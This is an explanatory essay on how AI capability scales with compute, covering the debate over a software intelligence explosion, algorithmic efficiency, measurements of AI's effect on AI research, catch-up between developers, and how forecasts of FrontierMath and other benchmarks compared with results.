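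The data don't show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training compute, from a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year, which makes the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a different estimate for the same company and year, with 90 per cent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. They call the findings on substitution inconclusive.

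If $\sigma$ is above 1, the original condition holds, and $\lambda/\beta$ has to exceed 1 for growth to keep accelerating. If $\sigma$ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can accelerate for ever only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because, if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could have produced an explosion.

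At exactly 1, the ratio is multiplied by labour's share. An automatic summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) puts compute's share at about two-thirds. That leaves about one-third for labour, so the estimate of 1.9 for language models would drop to 0.6.

The ceiling on how much AI researchers can speed up software progress can still be high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives the example of $\rho = -0.2$, or a $\sigma$ of 0.83, where an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up progress about 30-fold. In a forum comment, Whitfill accepted that $\sigma$ may change over time, in which case progress could accelerate for a while and then fade once $\sigma$ fell below 1.

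Much of the disagreement is about whether experiments have to be large. Forethought points out that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the same software also allows larger effective models, so the number of full-size experiments does not change. Small experiments would solve the problem if researchers could rely on them. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But a fixed reduction of that kind gives only a one-time gain. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

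Training time is another constraint, since each new generation of models can take months to train. Forethought suggests using part of each gain to shorten training. A 30-fold improvement in training efficiency could make the next run a third as long and its model effectively ten times as large. If every run is shorter than the last, training time delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it. Each generation then improves less, because part of the gain goes to speed.

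### Algorithms that work better at scale

In the feedback model, software and compute are separate multipliers, so a tenfold software gain is worth the same on any stock of chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues undid recent changes in a small model one at a time.

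Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together with the change of basic design, they made the small model 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Even with generous allowances for untested changes, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

They found that most of the rest came from the move from LSTMs, older networks that process text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extrapolating to 2017 levels of compute gave a 77-fold advantage.

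This pattern follows from the training law if the new design has a larger exponent. Suppose that the old design has the exponent $\alpha_1$, the new one has $\alpha_2$, and both have the same floor. To match a new model trained with compute $C$, an old one needs compute proportional to $C^{\alpha_2/\alpha_1}$, so the saving grows as

$$C^{\,\alpha_2/\alpha_1 - 1}$$

If the exponent rises from 0.10 to 0.12, for example, the saving grows by a factor of about 1.6 with every tenfold increase in compute. A change that doesn't affect the exponent saves the same fraction of compute at every scale.

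Of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, only the move to Transformers clearly altered the exponent. Hoffmann's better balance between model size and training text also helped more at large scale, but without a simple change of exponent. Extrapolating to 2023, they estimated that the two changes reduced the computing power needed by factors of 352 and 3.7, out of a total reduction of 3,360. Together, these make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the size of the gain at the frontier is uncertain. The widening gap between Transformers and the earlier design is more certain, because it appeared within the experiments.

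Measured progress in algorithms may therefore partly reflect growth in compute. If developers had invented nothing after the Transformer and had only trained larger Transformers each year, the compute saving relative to an LSTM would have kept rising, even though there would have been no progress relative to the first Transformer.

This weakens the case for an explosion on fixed chips, though perhaps less than it seems. A developer who discovered the Transformer while owning a large stock of chips would immediately get its full advantage at that scale, but not the further gains from using it on ever larger machines. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were buying more compute and looking for ways to use it. With a fixed stock, they or their AI systems might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.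 Nobody has tested how much improvement they would find.

Scaling exponents can apparently still improve. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, trained models that gain extra layers partway through training. At $10^{20}$ operations, a standard Transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same loss. To check that the advantage grows with compute, they trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model using 8 times the largest amount of compute in their fits. Its loss matched the predicted curve, and the advantage had grown to 1.8-fold.

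They project a 2.7-fold advantage at $10^{25}$ operations, which is 8,000 times the compute used in the test. The projection depends on the exponent holding well beyond the short range over which the test supports it. Even if it does, the advantage grows by only about 11 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. The same model used a twentieth of the compute to match a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks, but most of that reduction must come from other improvements made since 2020.

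### Measurements of AI's effect on AI research

The feedback depends on how much AI speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues collected the available figures, many of which come from companies measuring how much their own products speed up their own work.

| Measurement | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
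| Staff's own estimate of their productivity gain | Anthropic | About 4-fold with Claude Mythos Preview |
| Research decisions, AI against human researchers | Anthropic | AI better in 64% of cases in April 2026, against 50% for models of 2025 |
| Share of research compute that runs coding agents | OpenAI | Grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |
| Technical workers' own estimate of their productivity gain | METR | 1.4-fold to 2-fold |

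All of these point towards a growing effect, but none measures research progress. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without learning eight times as much about how to train a model. OpenAI's figure shows that the company finds coding agents worth paying for, but it doesn't include the starting share, which was probably tiny. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. When Claude Code came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any gain for engineers, and one influential experiment that year found that AI made them less productive.

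METR also ran a more direct test, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' work costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. They seem to have used up the easy ideas, much like the agents in Lim and colleagues' experiments, which kept refining one plan. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so its shape is only a rough guide.

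### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues use these figures to estimate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their model, that requires

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of AI on research} \times \text{effect of algorithms on AI} > 1$$

Each term is an elasticity. They set the first to 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had roughly tripled each year. For the third, they measure AI capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold increase in training compute has raised this score by about 15 points, and they assume a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. For the loop to sustain itself, those 15 points would have to make research about ten times as productive, or around 15 per cent more productive per point.

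Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. If AI made no difference to research then and a fourfold difference by 2026, each point added about 9 per cent, and the product of the three terms is a little under 0.6. With METR's lower survey figures, it would be between 0.1 and 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough, but they expect that it is getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

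The result depends heavily on the first term. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when counting every stage of development. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent per point, below their 9 per cent. But compute for coding agents is growing rapidly, so research inputs may now be more than tripling each year, which would lower the return.

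In October 2026, Tadepalli calculated what would happen if AI kept taking over research tasks at the recent rate. The calculation has two conditions, each with its own ratio that must exceed 1. First, AI has to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do; otherwise a fixed stock of chips has to spread the same total output over more and more tasks. Second, AI has to learn new tasks quickly enough; otherwise the work that only people can do will hold up everything else.

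For new tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining research work. The resulting ratio is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. This part is fragile because the mix of short and long tasks comes from METR's test suite, which METR built to measure AI systems and which may be quite different from a research laboratory's workload.

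For efficiency, the ratio is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52, so it could easily be on either side of the threshold. One estimate behind it, based on the falling price of answers at a fixed quality, is that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, which gives a ratio of about 1.4. Another, based on the part of the gains reported by Gundlach and colleagues that doesn't depend on scale, is growth of about 9 per cent a year, which gives a ratio of 0.1.

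Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, since it only reflects the input ranges. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it excludes the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Efficiency was the weaker of the two ratios in 80 per cent of the simulations, and knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

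Neither calculation accounts for companies reinvesting their revenue in chips. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more compute, and this second loop could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. This loop would probably be slower, because data centres take time to build.

An acceleration could also end soon after it began, because AI systems are likely to be better at improving some parts of training than others, especially parts where they can check the result quickly. If two parts of a training run each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute one of them needs by a factor of a thousand, the whole run still needs slightly more than half of the original compute. Almost all further savings then have to come from the other part.

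## What decides the pattern, and how to forecast with it

AI research might speed up for a while and then stall because one part of the work is hard to improve. Its returns curve would then have one pattern followed by another. Most of the other cases also change pattern, either along the curve or when measured in a different unit. The table therefore gives one unit for each case and the gain from ten times the compute in the range researchers have measured.

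| Case | Unit | Pattern | Main cause | Gain from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Score out of 100 | Rise, then a plateau | New method, then the maximum of the measure | 6.7 points across all methods, under 1 point for the older method alone |
| Weather | Error of three-day temperature forecast | Logarithmic or shallow power law | Small errors double every day or two | 0.33 °F, or about 0.7 days of lead time |
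| Chess | Elo | Logarithmic across history, flattening for any one program | Each extra ply multiplies the positions | 242 points across history, about 120 for a 1990s program |
| Factoring | Length of the number | Threshold for one number, nearly logarithmic for the record | Each extra digit multiplies the cost | About 85 bits near the current record |
| Language-model training | Reducible loss | Power law | Each halving takes about 90 times the compute | 30% less reducible loss |
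| Reinforcement learning | Pass rate | S-shaped | Fixed model and fixed set of problems | About 80% of the possible gain at the steepest point, then 9% |
| Length of task | 50% time horizon | Power law within a model family | Many steps must all succeed | 2.8 times the length |
| AI research | Software efficiency | Unknown, possibly increasing | Better AI helps to build better AI | Nobody has measured it |

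The gains for proteins and weather, and the larger figure for chess, also include the effect of better methods and data. The table leaves out oil exploration because BP's figure depends on an assumed decline.

### Six causes

Often each step of improvement takes a multiple of the compute that the previous step took. The step is a ply in chess, a digit in factoring and a halving of the reducible loss in language models. If the multiple stays the same, the number of steps grows with the logarithm of compute, at a rate that depends on the multiple. Ten more plies take Stockfish 17 about ten times the compute, while ten more halvings of the loss would take over $10^{19}$ times. A forecaster can estimate the multiple for factoring from the algorithm before anyone runs it, but the multiple for language models comes only from experiments, and nobody knows how far beyond them it holds.

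Missing information produces a plateau below the best possible score. No amount of computation can make up for atmospheric measurements missing from a weather model's data, or for opinions that hardly appear in a language model's training text. Researchers can check for this by adding data while holding compute fixed, to see whether the score improves.

A measure with a maximum flattens near the top whether or not the system is still improving. A harder test shows which is the case, as the unbalanced openings did for Stockfish. Errors in a test's answer key lower the maximum score a system can reach.

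When a task requires many steps to all succeed, progress on single steps shows up late in the overall score, so a forecaster should also track the error rate per step or the probability a model assigns to the right answer.

Returns can increase when the output feeds back into the next round of work. The sign of this is that each doubling takes less time than the last while the number of researchers and chips stays constant. AI companies have kept adding both, so nobody has been able to look for it directly.

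A new method shifts the whole curve, and you can't predict the shift from the old curve. Nobody could have predicted AlphaFold from Rosetta@home's results. A curve measured with the present method is therefore closer to a minimum than to a central forecast, at least while people keep looking for better methods.

These causes usually act together. When a language model takes a mathematics test, each improvement in training takes a multiple of the computing power the last one took, many steps have to succeed, and the score has a maximum. As computing power increases, the score stays flat, then rises steeply, then flattens again. The shape of the curve alone doesn't show which cause produced which part.

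### When a developer with less compute catches up

Whether a measure has a maximum also decides whether heavier spending gives a lasting lead. Fogelson and colleagues compare two developers. One spends the same amount on training every year, and its effective compute grows $a$-fold a year because hardware and algorithms improve. The other also raises its spending, so its effective compute grows $b$-fold, with $b > a > 1$. If both start at $C_0$, and $P$ is performance as a function of compute, the gap after $t$ years is

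$$\Delta(t) = P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)$$

Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero for every choice of $a$, $b$ and $C_0$, and "mighty" if it doesn't. "Meek" refers to developers with small budgets, after the biblical line that the meek shall inherit the earth. Fogelson and colleagues assume that $P$ is differentiable and that it never falls as compute rises, since a developer can always keep its previous model.

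Every measure with an upper limit is meek. Both developers approach the same limit, and the one with less compute gets there later. A measure without an upper limit is meek exactly when

$$\lim_{C \to \infty} \frac{P(C)}{\log \log C} = 0$$

which means that performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This second result has a regularity condition. The derivative of $P$ with respect to $\log\log C$ must eventually be monotone, so that beyond some point it never switches between rising and falling. Without the condition, performance could climb in steps of equal height that come further and further apart. It could then grow more slowly than $\log\log C$, and yet the gap would reopen at every step.

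The double logarithm comes from the exponential growth in compute. The logarithm of $b^t C_0$ is $t \log b + \log C_0$, which grows linearly with time, so the ratio of the two developers' logarithms approaches $\log b / \log a$. Taking the logarithm again turns this fixed ratio into a fixed difference. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that each year hardware provides 1.36 times as much compute per dollar, better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.8, and leading developers triple their spending. The first two factors multiply to give $a$ of about 3.8, and all three give $b$ of about 11.4. On a measure equal to $\log\log C$, the gap would settle at 0.6. On a logarithmic measure that gains 100 points with each tenfold increase in compute, it would grow by 48 points a year indefinitely, and on a rising power law it would grow exponentially.

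Almost any unbounded measure that visibly improves is therefore mighty. Raising compute from $10^{20}$ to $10^{30}$ operations increases $\log\log C$ only from 3.8 to 4.2, so a measure that grew even more slowly would look like a plateau. Fogelson and colleagues also prove that the classification stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, although catching up then takes longer.

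The two software engineers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same models, because one wants them to make fewer mistakes and the other wants them to complete longer tasks. The next table shows both cases, using the constants from the paper's illustration, in which the leading developer's 50 per cent time horizon doubles every seven months.

| Years after GPT-4 | Success on four-hour tasks, leading developer | Same, fixed budget | Time horizon, leading developer | Same, fixed budget |
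|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 11% | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes |
| 5 | 87% | 41% | 37 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 8 | 99% | 79% | 1,300 hours | 18 hours |
| 10 | 99.9% | 92% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

The engineer who cares about accuracy will eventually see little difference between the two developers, but the gap in accuracy first widens for about five years, to nearly 50 percentage points. Fogelson and colleagues warn that such gaps generally widen before they narrow. The numbers are stylised, and METR's more recent measurements have risen faster than this trend.

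The theorem implies that export controls on chips only delay a rival on a bounded measure, but can preserve a lasting gap on an unbounded one. Some dangerous abilities, such as guiding a beginner through the key steps of making a weapon, do most of their harm once a system passes a certain level. These abilities count as bounded, so developers with small budgets would eventually have them too.

All this assumes that improvements in hardware and algorithms reach everyone. If leading companies keep some of them secret, the others catch up more slowly, but they still catch up as long as some progress is shared. The theorem also isn't useful for contests in which the best system takes the whole prize, because even a tiny lead is enough to win.

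### From compute to value in five steps

A forecaster can get from computing power to practical consequences in five steps: project compute, convert it to effective compute, find the corresponding score on a general capability scale, work out what a system with that score can do on a particular task, and estimate what that is worth.

The projection of compute rests on the longest record. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, finds that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that trend continues, the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest at the time of the report. Epoch AI considers this feasible, but the hardware would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, or a shortage of chips or power could slow the growth.

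The report's figures also imply a limit to the growth of training runs. A leading training run used about 2.5 per cent of the installed capacity of leading AI chips, and that capacity is growing only 2.3-fold a year. If training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, a single run would need every such chip in the world within five to seven years.

Converting compute to effective compute is much less certain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from METR's time horizons that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Their estimate is close to the 2.8 that Fogelson and colleagues use, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37.

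For the general scale, one option is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It exists because single benchmarks don't last long enough to show a trend. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, they tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years. The index uses a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each AI model $m$ has a capability $c_m$, and each benchmark $j$ has a difficulty $d_j$ and a steepness $s_j$. In its usual form, such a model gives the expected score as

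$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_j (c_m - d_j)}}$$

A computer then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. GPT-5 mini, for example, has an index score of about 142 at its medium setting. Its results of 78 per cent on a mock AIME mathematics competition and 19 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems, both contribute to that score.

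Like Elo, the index has no true zero. Fogelson and colleagues cite the finding that it rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.8 a year, effective compute grows 12.6-fold a year. At about 15 points for each tenfold increase, the figure Cunningham and colleagues used for AI research, the index would rise by 16 or 17 points a year. It would rise by 14 points a year at the low end of the confidence interval for algorithms and 33 at the high end.

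A single score can't describe a system that is much better at some things than others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores two points lower overall but beats Astra on software, with 167. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores equals about a 2.5-fold increase.

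The score on a particular benchmark can rise very unevenly even when the index rises steadily. Suppose the odds of success triple with every five-point gain in the index. A system that solves 10 per cent of the problems now would solve about 81 per cent after a gain of 16.5 points, and 99 per cent after another 16.5. A forecaster needs some results from the steep part of the curve to know where that part lies.

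This fourth step therefore fails for tasks on which no system has yet made progress. *AI in 2030* gives the example of proving a substantial new theorem without human help. Larger models had shown little improvement at this, and Epoch AI said it was uncertain whether that would continue. About a year later, AI systems were settling open problems.

A model that does well on one kind of task may also do poorly on a similar one. GPT-6 Astra answered nearly every question on the hardest level of FrontierMath but scored only 3 per cent on Epoch AI's test of open Erdős problems.

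The last step, from ability to value, has the weakest support. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tries to measure how much AI speeds up programming. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates a 2x speedup and treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4x. The update's simplest forecast assumes that the gain, meaning the speedup minus 1, grows exponentially. A gain of 0.04 would need between four and five doublings to reach 1, so the forecast depends heavily on which value is right today.

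### If the growth of compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues skip the general scale and go directly from compute to the length of task that AI can complete. In their model, the time horizon is a power law in effective compute, with the elasticity $\gamma$. If $g_Y$, $g_C$ and $g_A$ are the growth rates of the horizon, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, then

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

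Only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress in this model, and ideas get harder to find as in the feedback model. In the long run, $g_A$ is then $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of experimental compute. If compute for training and for experiments both grow at the rate $g$,

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

The horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of compute, so halving compute growth halves the horizon's growth. With $\gamma$ at 0.454 and $\lambda/\beta$ estimated at 0.95 for OpenAI, the constant of proportionality is 0.89, close to the ratio of about 1 in OpenAI's record.

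For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed that spending would keep growing after that at its 2029–2030 rate, and that computation per dollar would keep improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. On these projections, compute grows at about its old pace until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Effect of the slowdown |
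|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | About 2 years later |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years later |

The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the horizon's doubling time went from 7 to 14 months, a milestone two doublings away would come 14 months late, and one six doublings away would come 42 months late.

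The result depends more on some assumptions than on others. When Whitfill and colleagues added researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent. But there were signs in the data from Llama and Qwen that $\gamma$ falls as compute rises. In a version of the model that allowed for this, the slowdown delayed one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

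Their timetable already looks too slow. With a doubling time of seven months, a trend that reaches one-month tasks in 2029 reaches one-week tasks in about 2028. If the second-hand report about GPT-6 Astra is right, AI reached one-week tasks in 2026. The projected slowdown hasn't started, so this doesn't refute the idea that growth in the horizon will slow when growth in compute does. But it does suggest that something other than compute, such as the expansion of reinforcement learning, has added to recent growth. The model also assumes that AI systems can't speed up research without extra chips.

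### How earlier forecasts turned out

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the actual results. The second column of the table includes the scores of o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
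|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks, human baseline = 1 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

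The forecasts of benchmark scores were good, with one large miss on cybersecurity, but the revenue forecast was off by almost half. Part of this error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure instead of the true one, about $6.4 billion. Many participants also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew 4.8-fold. People who can predict how capable AI systems will be may still be poor at predicting how much customers will pay for them.

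Participants weren't typical of experts. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that the accuracy of their benchmark forecasts would naively put the world on track for that date. But participants who expected it later forecast the benchmarks about equally well, so one year of accurate forecasts is weak evidence for either group's long-range view.

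Other panels have underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that forecasters with outstanding records, as well as experts, did so on three earlier benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

A newer survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about METR's 80 per cent time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours in April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, the slow trend since 2019. The experts' median date for eight hours was 2030, but at seven months per doubling the horizon would reach eight hours in late 2027. They must have expected either a sharp slowdown or a break in the trend.

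### FrontierMath and the plateau that didn't last

In October 2025 the best score in a single run on the lower three of FrontierMath's four difficulty levels was 29 per cent. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) examined how much higher the models of the time could score with repeated attempts. GPT-5 solved 29 per cent of the problems with one attempt and 46 per cent with 32, but each doubling of attempts added about one percentage point less than the one before. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never exceed 50 per cent, however many attempts it made. As a check, Epoch AI gave it another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and all of them failed.

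Other models solved some different problems. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 that no other system had solved, probably because only it could search the web for information the others lacked. All the systems together had solved 57 per cent of the problems, and Epoch AI guessed that no number of further attempts would bring them above 70 per cent.

That was a plateau for a fixed set of models, and Epoch AI didn't extend it to later ones. It projected that a single run would reach 70 per cent in the first half of 2026, and found this believable. In July 2025, forecasters on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, had put the chance of reaching 80 per cent by the end of 2026 at 57 per cent, in the market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*.

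Errors in the test probably caused part of the plateau. Epoch AI had allowed for errors in up to 10 per cent of the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the final update addressed errors in 42 per cent. If errors made a third of the problems impossible to get right, even a perfect model would have scored only about 67 per cent, close to the estimated limit of 70. The match may be a coincidence, and a 67 per cent ceiling can't explain why GPT-5 on its own levelled off below 50.

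The best score on Tier 4, the hardest level, was 6.25 per cent, or three problems out of 48, at the launch in July 2025. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gave 10 to 20 per cent as the most likely range for the end of that year. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported that the record stood at 19 per cent until GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31 per cent in January, so the forecast was right. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* still called Tier 4 "largely unsaturated".

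Forecasts for the end of 2026 were much too low. In February, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* implied a median of about 64 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of 90 or more. By 9 May the median had risen only to about 68, and the chance of 90 or more was still 4 per cent. Epoch AI released the corrected problems on 12 June, and by 16 June traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* were almost certain that a model would reach 80 per cent that year.

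In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI rounds this to 98 per cent in *GPT-6 Astra*. Later that month, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that Astra had also solved the last problem.

The rise in scores looks steeper than it was because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If no model could have earned a point on those 19, GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38 per cent in the spring meant it had solved about 60 per cent of the sound problems. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems and their solutions. Even if Astra had learned all 28, it would still have had to solve about a dozen others to get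 its score.

The choice of curve explains much of the remaining error. A straight line through the scores of July 2025 and January 2026 reaches about 60 per cent in September and 75 by the end of the year. An S-shaped curve through the same two scores, like the one behind the Capabilities Index, reaches 80 to 85 per cent in September, or more than 90 without the faulty problems. This calculation has the benefit of hindsight, and the first score rests on only three solved problems. But the traders' median forecast was below even the straight line, so they seem to have expected progress to slow just as the score was entering the steepest part of the curve.

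On Metaculus, 143 forecasters answered the question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*. Their forecasts would have provided another comparison, but Metaculus annulled the part about Tier 4.

Forecasters now face the same difficulty with the open Erdős problems. Astra's 3 per cent success rate is based on only two successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 10 per cent. Going from 0.4 to 10 per cent would take almost a year if the odds of success improved as quickly as they did in the first months of Tier 4.
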